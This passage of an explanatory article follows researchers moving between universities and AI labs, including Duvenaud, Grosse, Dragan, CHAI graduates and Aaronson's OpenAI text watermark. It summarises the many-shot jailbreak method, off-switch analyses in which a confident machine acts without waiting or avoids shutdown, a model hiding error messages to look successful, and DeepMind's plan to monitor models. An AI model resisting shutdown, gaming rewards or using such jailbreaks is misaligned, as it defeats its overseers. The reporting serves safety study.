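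An obvious objection is that people would own the machines and collect the profits. Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy, which held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He doubts that people could keep their property rights if they produced nothing and no longer understood the economy. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of the income. His example is also not very alarming, since the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer while the country grew much richer.

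Duvenaud takes another objection more seriously. If everyone had a loyal and highly intelligent AI adviser, these advisers could warn people early and help them act together. He called this the biggest reason for hope. But governments might not allow citizens to have advisers that could organise effective opposition, and people don't always prevent disasters they see coming. In an online comment, he said the main uncertainty was whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter at once. He imagined states in an arms race all sending AI diplomats, which might negotiate peace or find cleverer ways to threaten one another.

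Nobody can yet test this, and the paper's case depends on historical comparisons and on how strong one expects competition to be. Critics accept much of the mechanism the paper describes but disagree with it about how well people would respond.

### Why he left, and whether a lab could have hosted the work

Duvenaud has explained his choice of new subject more fully in public than his departure. He told 80,000 Hours that he got started partly by asking people at different labs what would happen after they built an aligned AI, since a government would surely demand a version that never refused its orders. In his online comment, he wrote that over two years he had asked many people at the major labs, including founders, how a good future with such systems would work. He wrote that most had clearly given it little thought, and that he heard of no plan that went much beyond "we'll solve alignment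 while avoiding an arms race".

The closest thing Duvenaud found was a checklist by Samuel Bowman, and even that had almost nothing on political power or the role of humans afterwards. This suggests he saw a gap that lab staff were not filling. It doesn't show that Anthropic stopped him from filling it, and if his stay was a sabbatical, he needed no special reason to return to Toronto.

The paper could have come from a lab. It required no unreleased model and hardly any computing power. When the interviewer asked what AI companies could do about the problem, Duvenaud said that solving it was beyond their scope but that they could monitor it. He praised the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the jobs people use Claude for. He said company safety policies deal with sudden catastrophes and have no good way to handle slow changes across a whole society.

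Duvenaud's job at Anthropic was also much narrower than a professorship. His team had to produce the evaluations that the company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and releasing models. A lab could have given him a job that let him write a speculative essay on the future of the state, but only if someone there decided it was worth a senior researcher's time. He needed no such approval at Toronto. Duvenaud said that tenure was serving its purpose by letting him work on a "crazy direction" that most people disagree with and in which he may have no special expertise. He has also criticised Anthropic publicly since leaving.

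He was less happy about his current colleagues. He said those in machine learning who expect human-level AI fairly soon have gone to the labs, including Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, and he described most of those who stayed as dismissive. He is hardly a neutral judge of people who disagree with him, but if he is right, a Toronto professor working on these questions has plenty of freedom and few colleagues nearby to discuss them with.

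Since July 2025, Duvenaud has helped organise three workshops on society after the arrival of human-level AI. At one of them, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University presented experiments on how AI-written text shapes what people write, which in turn influences AI. The experiments give researchers a way to measure one small part of the paper's argument about culture.

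Some of the follow-up work may again need companies, which hold most records of what people ask their chatbots. In 2026, Duvenaud and Douglas published a study of disempowerment in people's real use of language models with Mrinank Sharma, who had worked with Duvenaud on Anthropic papers. Duvenaud also spent nine months advising Workshop Labs, a startup that wanted to let people own AI assistants trained on their own knowledge, though he worried that it might speed up the replacement of workers.

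### The students and trainees

Bae and Cem Anil, the other doctoral student on the influence function project, were both working at Anthropic while Grosse supervised them. The three received equal credit for the core research and listed Toronto as their affiliation. Harvard's firewall between company work and student supervision would rule out this kind of overlap. The arrangement gave Bae and Anil access to models that no university had.

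Anil finished a doctorate under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton and became a research scientist on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where Grosse also works. Anil's research topics changed over that time. In an earlier paper, Anil, Grosse and two colleagues studied games in which a weak but trusted network has to judge possibly deceptive arguments from a stronger one. They tested the approach, which is close to the debate research at NYU, on small algorithmic tasks.

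At Anthropic, Anil was the first author of *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), with Grosse and Duvenaud among the co-authors. The paper showed that a prompt containing hundreds of examples of bad behaviour could get a model to imitate them. The attack had become possible only because labs had recently enabled their models to read much longer prompts, so this research question, unlike the earlier one, arose from a commercial product feature. Several of Duvenaud's former students have also gone to companies, including Anthropic, xAI and Google.

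Grosse now also trains people outside doctoral programs. MATS's page *Roger Grosse* lists places in Toronto for fellows who want to improve influence functions or apply them to alignment. Applicants need experience with the internals of language models and a strong background in statistics or applied mathematics. They should also be able to work alone for weeks at a time, from reading the literature to interpreting their results. Grosse prepares projects that fellows can start immediately, but lets exceptional fellows pursue their own ideas.

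This passes on a Toronto research programme without waiting five years for a doctorate, and the fellows don't have to join Anthropic. Duvenaud has done the same. He and his co-authors have been working with Gideon Futerman, a MATS fellow, on a more detailed account of how people could lose control of institutions even while they can still switch the AI systems off.

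## Anca Dragan and the Berkeley graduates who went to the labs

Anca Dragan is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, a more senior lab job than Bowman, Grosse or Duvenaud took. At Berkeley she also helped lead the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded in 2016. CHAI has trained alignment researchers for longer than the groups at New York University and Toronto, and it lists its former students publicly, so readers can count where they went.

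### From robot arms to Gemini

Dragan trained as a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon. In a lecture at Berkeley on October 4, 2023, she said that when she was a graduate student, roboticists worked hard on getting robots to complete tasks but paid little attention to defining the objective. Brown's *AI agents that do what we want* gives Dragan's main example, the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which carries water as instructed but floods the room because the spell has no stopping condition. Real objectives are harder to define because a robot has to balance several things at once. A robot whose objective includes efficiency but not courtesy will be rude to the people around it, and sometimes unsafe.

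Her group, the InterACT Lab, studied how a machine can use what people do and say to work out what they want. *Anca Dragan*, a profile from the University of California's CITRIS, describes alignment as one of the lab's core problems, for language models and recommendation systems as well as for robots and cars. People are hard to learn from because they don't reliably act in their own interest. In the lecture, Dragan cited a study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured posts likely to make people angry. People click on such posts but don't necessarily want more of them.

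Dragan was a surprising recruit for a company trying to build general AI. In an undated statement on her Future of Life Institute page, she called herself "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI any time soon. She worried instead that even capable but narrow tools could have catastrophic side effects.

By the time she moved, though, Dragan was asking her questions about large language models too. In the abstract of her talk *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, she argued that existing methods for making these models helpful and truthful were falling short. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Dragan thought that reward models often learned something easier that only correlates with a good answer, and that they misinterpreted human feedback, both problems that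 roboticists had already encountered.

According to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 on how AI companies are emptying universities, Dragan made clear when she joined DeepMind that she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. This is a second-hand report, as the article does not quote her, but it is believable because the reward models she had been criticising are part of the labs' training runs. A university group can study small imitations of these models but can't change how DeepMind trains Gemini.

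Dragan herself presents the move more as a continuation of her earlier work. In the abstract of *What to optimize for*, an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, she wrote that she had always found the question of what to optimise deeper and harder than how to optimise it. She had pursued the first question with robot arms, then in her Berkeley lab and at the self-driving car company Waymo, and was now pursuing it with Gemini. On this account, she took a question she had worked on at Berkeley to a place where the answer would affect a product.

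### Her two posts in late 2026

Dragan was running safety and alignment at DeepMind by August 2024, when the company's podcast introduced her as the lead in the episode *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024). Her current professional profile lists her as director at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley, and CHAI still lists her among its faculty. These sources don't show how she divides her time. Directing a large organisation leaves little time for a professor's normal duties, so she is most likely on leave. If so, Berkeley has renewed it at least twice, because the University of California grants leave for no more than a year at a time. Like Bowman, she has had no fixed deadline for choosing between the university and the company. Her Berkeley colleague Jelani Nelson, a theoretical computer scientist, has also taken leave.

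Google reorganised DeepMind while Dragan was there. In early August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* describes pressure over late models and departing researchers, and some employees feared that the once-independent lab was losing influence within Google. Google also concentrated its AI leadership in Mountain View, California (The Straits Times, *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026). Mountain View is about an hour's drive from Berkeley, so the change of location does not disadvantage Dragan.

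Later that month, in a change closer to her work, Google announced that it would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tests whether models help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini developers were building, according to the summary in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

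"Responsibility" and "safety and alignment" are different units at DeepMind, and there is no good evidence that Dragan's own organisation moved or that she lost her post. The reorganisation still matters for anyone in her position because it shows that a company can put a safety team under its lobbyists by internal email, which Berkeley could not do to a tenured professor's lab.

### How an assistance game works

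CHAI's best-known idea is the assistance game, in which a machine must serve a human goal it doesn't know. *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017) records Dragan's early explanation of the reasoning behind it, which is that an agent should stay uncertain about its objective and treat what people tell it as evidence about that objective.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, set out the formal version in 2016 with his advisers Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. There are two players, a human H and a machine R. At each step the world is in some state *s*, both players act, and the next state depends on *s* and on the two actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ. They receive a shared reward

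*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability distribution over it. Both try to maximise the same quantity, the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ) ]

The machine never observes the reward directly, since that would give θ away. It learns by watching. If *b*(θ) is its current belief and π(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ) is the probability that a person with goal θ would do what this person has just done, then Bayes' rule gives

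new *b*(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) × π(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ)

Suppose a software agent is booking a train for a traveller who cares mainly about either price or speed, and the agent considers both equally likely. The right ticket is worth 10 to the traveller and the wrong one −5. The agent can also ask the traveller, which always gets a true answer, but the annoyance subtracts 1, so asking is worth 9. If the agent gives probability *p* to the likelier goal, buying the matching ticket without asking is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 5.

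At the start *p* is 0.5 and guessing is worth 2.5, so the agent should ask. Suppose it then sees the traveller book a cheap hotel. It assumes that people who care about cost do this 80 percent of the time and people in a hurry 20 percent. Its belief in "cost" rises to 80 percent and guessing is worth 7, so it should still ask. After a second cheap hotel, the belief is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 percent. Guessing is now worth about 9.1, so the agent should buy the cheap ticket without asking.

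| What the agent has seen | Belief that cost matters most | Value of buying the cheap ticket | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 2.5 | 9 | Ask |
| One cheap hotel | 80% | 7 | 9 | Ask |
| Two cheap hotels | 94% | 9.1 | 9 | Buy |

The agent asks questions without being programmed to, because it is unsure and a mistake would be serious. It stops when the answer is no longer worth the interruption. An agent that first settled on a single best estimate of the goal and then pursued it would buy the cheap ticket after one cheap hotel, and get 7 on average instead of 9. Rohin Shah and colleagues at CHAI made this argument in 2020 against the usual practice of learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards, which is roughly how companies train chatbots.

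The human is also a player in the game and knows that the machine is watching. A traveller in a hurry might deliberately book an expensive hotel, losing 0.5, if the machine will take this as a clear sign that speed matters. The machine then doesn't need to ask, and the payoff is 9.5 instead of 9. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers showed that people in such a game generally do best by teaching the machine rather than acting as they would alone. Jaime Fernandez Fisac and other CHAI students later worked out a version in which the human tries to be instructive and the machine expects this, and found that the pair cooperated better.

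All of this depends on the agent's model of human behaviour. Suppose the traveller's employer refuses to pay for expensive hotels. Both cheap bookings then provide no evidence, and the true probability is still 50 percent. The agent's model omits this rule, so the agent is 94 percent sure, doesn't ask, and gets 2.5 on average when it could have had 9. Correct reasoning from a bad model has made it overconfident, the same kind of mistake that Dragan described in reward models that misinterpret human feedback.

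### Whether the machine would let people switch it off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell applied the same approach to shutdown in 2017. They asked whether a machine unsure of its goal would still have a reason to avoid being turned off, as a machine with a fixed goal does.

Suppose an agent is considering deleting a folder of old files. It estimates an 80 percent chance that this would help its user, worth 10, and a 20 percent chance that it would destroy something important, worth −20. Deleting the folder at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. The agent can also announce the plan and wait. A user who knows what is in the folder will allow the deletion if it is helpful and switch the agent off if it isn't, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

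In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action to the human, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either E[*U*] or 0. A machine whose only objective is the human's goal therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working. A working switch serves the machine's own objective, because being switched off shows that it was about to do harm.

This result depends on the human pressing the button correctly. Suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, in either direction. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*, and it beats immediate deletion only if the user errs less than a third of the time. If the agent grows more confident and puts the chance of helping at 98 percent, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*. The agent will then act without waiting for a user who errs more than about 4 percent of the time.

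Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the confidence is justified. Smitha Milli, another CHAI student, argued with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell in 2017 that a machine which always obeys an imperfect person serves that person worse than one that sometimes overrules a mistaken order. This is true if the machine understands the person well. But an off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, and in 2018 Ryan Carey gave examples in which an error in the machine's set of possible goals removed its reason to accept shutdown. In the deletion example, the programmers might have left out the possibility that the user must keep certain records by law. The machine would then give that goal a probability of zero, and no evidence could raise it.

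The 2017 analysis also assumed that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. In 2024 CHAI intern Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped that assumption. They found that even a machine assisting a perfectly rational person would sometimes do best to avoid being switched off, because it may know that its planned action is good when the person can't tell. Letting the two communicate more never makes them worse off overall, but limited communication can make the machine defer less to the person.

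In an interview, Filan (2021) asked Hadfield-Menell when and how AI systems should defer to people. The assistance game gives a way to calculate the answer for a given case, provided that someone can write down the possible goals and a realistic model of the person.

For years this was practical only in toy problems, because planning over beliefs takes much more computation as the number of possible goals grows. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, a CHAI doctoral student, worked with Dragan, Russell and others to train an assistant that helps build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their method, AssistanceZero, adapted the planning algorithm behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. It did better than imitation learning, and people who used the assistant needed fewer actions to finish a building. Helping in Minecraft is still much simpler than answering a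 request typed to a chatbot, because nobody can list the possible goals behind such a request.

Dragan has also worked on avoiding the problem by having an assistant try to increase people's ability to get what they want without guessing what that is. A person might similarly clear a path without knowing where someone is going. She listed this approach among her safety interests in the Future of Life Institute statement. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, part of Shallow Review's overview of alignment research, lists a recent paper of this kind, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which Dragan co-wrote with Berkeley's Sergey Levine and others. So she has continued to publish with Berkeley researchers on questions associated with Berkeley since becoming a director at DeepMind.

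### What carried over to Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published its plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, by then at DeepMind, is the first author and Dragan is the last, a position that usually marks the senior author in computer science. Other authors with Berkeley ties include Scott Emmons, who took a doctorate under Russell, and Alex Turner, a former research fellow at CHAI.

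The plan addresses risks serious enough to harm humanity as a whole. It focuses mostly on misuse, in which a person gets dangerous help from a model, and misalignment, in which the model knowingly does harm that its developers did not intend. The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment.

The first line of defense is to train the model well. The plan relies on "amplified oversight", DeepMind's term for scalable oversight, of which debate is a leading example. The developers would also train the model on difficult and unusual cases so that it behaves well in situations people haven't checked. The second line of defense is there in case this training fails. Developers would treat the model somewhat like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access and using other systems to monitor it.

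The second line of DeepMind's plan is the clearest break with the assistance game, in which the machine and the human receive the same reward by definition. The machine in that game may not know what the human wants, but it has no conflicting goal. DeepMind's plan has to allow for a model that does, because nobody knows how to make a neural network adopt "whatever the human wants" as its reward. Training rewards certain behaviour, and the network may learn some other goal that produces the same behaviour during training. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave examples in a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation. In one, an agent learned to follow a partner that visited coloured spheres in the right order, then kept following when a new partner visited them in the wrong order.

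The plan keeps some of the older thinking. It includes research on making models estimate their own uncertainty so that developers know when to call in a person, which resembles the booking agent that asks before it buys. It also treats human feedback as a flawed signal, which was the starting point of Dragan's work on robots. Emmons's research is probably the most direct link. At Berkeley he helped to show how training on human feedback can lead a model to deceive people when it sees more of the situation than they do. For example, if a model is rewarded for appearing to have fixed a program, hiding the error messages can earn as much reward as fixing it. That analysis comes out of the assistance game's focus on who knows what, and amplified oversight is an attempt to solve the problem.

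DeepMind therefore took a diagnosis from Berkeley more than a method. The main method in the plan, debate, came from OpenAI researchers in 2018. The plan called for techniques that could fit into existing ways of training models and be ready at short notice, and assistance games would have required a different kind of system.

### Rohin Shah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell

Shah and Hadfield-Menell were at CHAI together, and both worked on machines that learn what to do for a person without being told. Both finished their doctoral studies in 2020, according to the CHAI page. Shah went to DeepMind and Hadfield-Menell to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he was due to start as an assistant professor in July 2021.

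Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of code, and joined CHAI only in his fourth year, after deciding that AI safety was important. At Berkeley he looked for ways to learn people's preferences without much effort from them. One idea was to infer those preferences from the state of their surroundings. If a robot enters a room and finds a fragile vase intact, people have probably been walking around it, and the robot should too. He also wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised other researchers' work for the field. He now leads DeepMind's team on the safety and alignment of general AI. His research has moved from what a machine should infer about people to what a trained network has learned and whether people can check what it has learned.

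Hadfield-Menell kept closer to the original question. In 2023 one of his students, Stephen Casper, organised a long review of the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the labs' standard way of training chatbots, with Xander Davies and 30 others. They separated difficulties that better engineering might remove from those built into the method. For example, a single reward function can't represent a society whose members want different things. Hadfield-Menell was the last author, and the co-authors included Dragan and the CHAI graduates Dorsa Sadigh and Thomas Krendl Gilbert. The review is a good example of what an academic tradition can do, because people who share a way of thinking about the problem criticised the companies' main method, and at least some of them were still willing to work for those companies.

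Berkeley graduates who became professors elsewhere have also trained researchers who later came to Berkeley. Julian Yocum studied under Hadfield-Menell at MIT and started a doctorate at CHAI in autumn 2024. Sadigh became a professor at Stanford, where she supervised Erdem Biyik. Biyik then came to Berkeley as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan and later joined the faculty at the University of Southern California. Much of Sadigh's and Biyik's work is in robotics, so they are alignment researchers only in the broad sense of "alignment" that the InterACT Lab used.

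Shah's team can change how Google trains and monitors its models. Hadfield-Menell can also have influence through his students as they go on to their own careers, perhaps some of them at Google, so the two men's careers shouldn't be read as a choice between influence and independence.

### Where CHAI's doctoral graduates went

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page lists 15 former members who did doctoral study there. Emmons, listed under affiliates, also did his doctorate there, which makes 16. The count below leaves out interns, undergraduates, research staff and people who came only as postdocs. The page is undated. Its newest doctoral student started in autumn 2025, so someone has edited it since then, but some entries are older.

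Placement strictly means a person's first lasting job, which may differ from their present one, so the table gives both. It shows temporary university research posts separately. Where the centre mentions no earlier job, the listed one counts as the first. The last two columns divide the present jobs by when the person's doctoral studies ended.

| Employer | First known job | Listed present job | Present job, finished by 2021 | Present job, finished later or still enrolled |
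|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| University, faculty post | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| University, postdoc | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-profit | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Other company | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** | **7** | **9** |

Of the five at frontier labs, Shah, Emmons and Michael Dennis are at Google DeepMind, and Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer are at OpenAI. None is at Anthropic, which hired several of the NYU and Toronto students. The three professors are Hadfield-Menell, Sadigh and Fisac. Fisac worked at Waymo before going to Princeton. Milli is at Meta, which counts here as another company, though counting it as a frontier lab would raise the labs' total to six.

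Just under a third of the graduates work at frontier labs, and half work for companies of any kind. That is lower than the 70.7 percent of new AI PhDs who went to industry in 2022, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report*, as quoted by 爱范儿. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first describes present jobs and the second describes first jobs. Counting first known jobs instead, seven of 16 CHAI graduates went to companies. On these numbers, CHAI seems to send a much smaller share of its graduates to the labs than its reputation might suggest.

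All three graduates who became professors finished by 2020. Of the nine people who finished after 2021 or have no recorded end date, four are at frontier labs, four are at non-profits, and none is a professor. This is what one would expect if the labs had begun to hire people who would once have become professors, but the numbers are tiny and there are other possible explanations. Some people take a faculty job only after several years elsewhere; Fisac did so after a shorter time at Waymo. The labs' safety teams were also much smaller in 2018, so earlier graduates had fewer jobs open to them there.

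Non-profits employ as many of the graduates as the labs do. Adam Gleave founded and runs FAR AI, a safety research organisation where Vael Gates also works. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Lawrence Chan evaluates language models at METR, and Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hadfield-Menell, is a research manager at MATS. An account limited to universities and labs would leave these people out. The non-profits can't grant tenure or doctorates, and they depend heavily on donors.

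Gates, Gilbert and Milli took university postdocs after their doctorates and then left academia. But among the former postdocs and research fellows who came to CHAI from other universities, Biyik and Karthika Mohan became professors, while Turner went to DeepMind. Counting only Berkeley's own doctoral students would therefore leave out at least two professors who came out of its academic alignment research.

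### How far the count can be trusted

The list is incomplete. Seven doctoral students whom the centre still describes as current started in 2019 or 2020, and most have probably finished by now. The frontier labs' share would be 52 percent (12 of 23) if all seven went to them and 22 percent if none did, so the labs could be anything from a minor destination to the main one.

Some of the entries are also wrong or out of date. Filan and Chan are each listed both as doctoral students and as employees elsewhere. Thanard Kurutach is listed at Cruise, whose robotaxi business General Motors stopped funding in December 2024. Rosie Campbell, who isn't in the count because she was on CHAI's staff, is listed at the non-profit Eleos AI Research in her heading but at OpenAI in her biography. An old page tends to miss recent moves, so it may understate how many people have joined the labs and how many have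 left them.

The count of five is probably too high if the question is whether CHAI prepares people for safety teams in particular, because not every job at a frontier lab is in safety. Going by the centre's descriptions, only Shah and Toyer are clearly on safety teams. Emmons works on alignment too, judging by his part in DeepMind's plan. Dennis researches how to generate training environments for AI agents, and Watkins researched learning with human help. Both subjects are useful for safety, but also for making models more capable.

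The hardest problem is that nobody knows what these people would have done without CHAI. The centre attracts students who already worry about AI, and Berkeley is close to most of the companies. Shah was persuaded before he joined, and with a Berkeley doctorate in computer science he could probably have found a job at a lab anyway. CHAI may have changed what he worked on when he got there. Measuring that would require a comparison group, such as students the centre nearly admitted, and no such study exists. It is also risky to treat anyone's present job as final. Abbeel was already a Berkeley professor when he spent 2016 and 2017 as a research scientist at OpenAI, and he was back at Berkeley afterwards, advising some of the students in this count.

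## Scott Aaronson, Aleksander Madry and Boaz Barak at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin, Aleksander Madry of MIT and Boaz Barak of Harvard all started in theoretical computer science, which uses mathematical proof to study what computers can do efficiently. Aaronson joined OpenAI in June 2022, Madry in 2023 and Barak in January 2024. Aaronson has since returned to his university, and Barak now works part-time at both Harvard and OpenAI. Madry announced in May 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI, and it is unclear where he works now.

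### Why a quantum theorist went to OpenAI

Aaronson is known for his work in quantum computing and had stayed out of AI safety for about 15 years. When readers of his blog asked what would persuade him to work on alignment, he said he would need a technical question he had some hope of solving. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious.

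In a 2023 interview with Filan, Aaronson said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments, because researchers need something outside themselves to show them when they are wrong. He thought alignment had lacked both for decades until models like GPT-3 made experiments possible, and that it still had no such theory.

In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* (2025), Aaronson recalled that Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI wanted theorists because, they argued, "we tried it and it worked" is not good enough when the concern is safety. Complexity theory, Aaronson's field, also has results that look relevant to scalable oversight. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover that may be lying. With the right questions, the checker will almost never accept a false claim. The proposal to supervise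 AI through debate borrowed from this idea. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the proposal, had been Aaronson's undergraduate student at MIT, and Aaronson described himself as following in his footsteps.

Aaronson announced the terms in a blog post, *OpenAI!* (2022). He would take one year of leave, work mostly from home in Texas and spend 30 percent of his time running UT Austin's Quantum Information Center and working with his students and postdocs. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement but could blog about his general thoughts on safety. He would not teach his undergraduate course on quantum information that year, and he said his biggest hesitation was about the students who had counted on it. Harvard's rules on leave would not have allowed the research he kept up at UT Austin.

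Aaronson planned to be back full-time after a year. By January 2024, he was telling The Texas Orator (*An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson*) that he was on leave "for a couple of years". On his university page, he dates the leave to the academic years 2022–23 and 2023–24.

### How to hide a signal in a choice of words

Aaronson's main project was a way to recognise text written by OpenAI's models. He first considered two simpler methods. OpenAI could log everything its models write and check suspicious passages against the log. But people edit what they copy, so the search would have to match fragments, and a clever user could exploit it to find out what other people had generated. OpenAI could also train a second model to tell human writing from machine writing. It had released a tool like this, which did better than chance but was far from reliable. Such tools will probably get worse as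 language models improve, since they are trained to predict what a person would write.

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's watermark keeps the probabilities but replaces the random draw with a pseudorandom function, which computes a number between 0 and 1 from a secret key and some text. The same key and text always give the same number, but it looks random to anyone without the key.

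The prototype used runs of five tokens. For each candidate, the software calculated a number *r* from the four previous tokens and the candidate. It then calculated *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* was the probability the model gave that candidate, and picked the candidate with the highest result.

Suppose the model is continuing the sentence "We stopped for lunch at a", and for simplicity each word is one token. The function receives "for lunch at a" plus each candidate:

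| Candidate | Probability *p* | Secret number *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| café | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| pub | 0.3 | 0.90 | **0.70** |
| diner | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The software writes "pub", although "café" was more likely. Because of the exponent, a less likely word needs a higher *r* to be chosen. Here, "café" would have needed an *r* above 0.84 to beat "pub", and "diner" would have needed one above 0.93.

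Readers notice nothing because each word still wins exactly as often as the model intended. Without the key, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that *r*^(1/*p*) comes out below some value *t* is *t*^*p*. Its probability density at *t* is therefore *p* × *t*^(*p*−1). For the candidate to win with that value, all its rivals must come out below *t*. Their probabilities add up to 1 − *p*, so the chance of this is *t*^(1−*p*). Multiplying the two gives

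*p* × *t*^(*p*−1) × *t*^(1−*p*) = *p*

The result is the same for every *t*, so adding it up from 0 to 1 gives a total chance of *p*. If the model gives "café" a probability of one half, it would still win half the time over many contexts. A user would have to break the cryptography to distinguish these choices from truly random ones. The same prompt always produces the same answer under this scheme, but Aaronson suggested mixing in some truly random choices, though this would weaken the watermark.

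### How someone with the key detects it

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the language model. It recalculates *r* for every token and adds up the values of ln(1/(1 − *r*)). The word "pub" contributes ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If a person wrote the text, the values of *r* are effectively random and each token contributes 1 on average. Watermarked text scores higher because the software favoured tokens with a high *r*.

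The size of the increase depends on how many real choices the model had. If it always chose between two equally likely words, the average contribution would rise to 1.5. A human text of 100 tokens would then score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, while a watermarked text of the same length would score about 150, with a standard deviation of 11. A cutoff at 125 would misclassify about 1 percent of each. With 400 tokens, the averages would be 400 and 600, and a cutoff at 500 would be wrong less than once in 100,000 texts.

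Often the model has almost no choice. After "The ball rolls down the", Aaronson's example, GPT was more than 99 percent sure that the next word was "hill", so the secret number hardly matters. A list of the first 200 prime numbers can carry very little signal. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/α)

where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model, and α is the acceptable error rate. Halving the entropy makes the required text four times as long, while reducing the error rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent only doubles it.

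The watermark survives light editing, because changing one word affects only the five runs of words that contain it. Longer runs would be easier to damage, and shorter ones would make the model favour the same words so often that people might notice. Aaronson had no defence against a student who has a weaker model paraphrase the essay, or who asks for the essay in French and puts it through a translation program.

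Publishing the watermarking key would let anyone check a text, but it would also let cheats keep editing their text until the detector no longer flagged it. Someone could also write offensive text with a valid watermark and blame OpenAI for it. If the key stays secret, outsiders such as the police have to trust OpenAI to tell them whether a text is watermarked. Aaronson wanted a version in which a public key detects the watermark and only a private key can insert it, but he did not know how to build one.

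### Why OpenAI did not release it

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a watermarking prototype that Aaronson said seemed to work very well. But in 2025 Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had never deployed it, partly because the company feared losing customers. That fear is reasonable for a single company, since people who want to hide their use of AI can switch to a rival without a watermark. There would be less reason for it if all the large companies adopted watermarks together.

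According to Aaronson, Google DeepMind did deploy a very similar method, SynthID. As of spring 2025, people had to apply to Google for access to the detector, so most people who might want to check an essay could not use it. He also wrote that California's planned requirement to watermark AI output from 2026 covered images, sound and video but exempted text.

Grosse's work at Anthropic required the company's models and training data. Aaronson's method treats the model as a black box that produces probabilities, so he could have proved the same theorem in Texas without access to either. The advantage of working at OpenAI was that the company could use the method on millions of people's text, but it decided not to.

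### The end of the Superalignment team and Aaronson's return

Aaronson belonged to the Superalignment team, which Leike and Sutskever led. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power, according to The Next Web. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was folding the team into its other research. Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

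Aaronson's leave continued after the break-up. He wrote that month, in *Openness on OpenAI*, that it was already due to end in the summer and that he would spend the remaining months trying to get the watermark deployed. He had lost the two people who recruited him and acted as his bosses, but he still had a permanent job in Texas.

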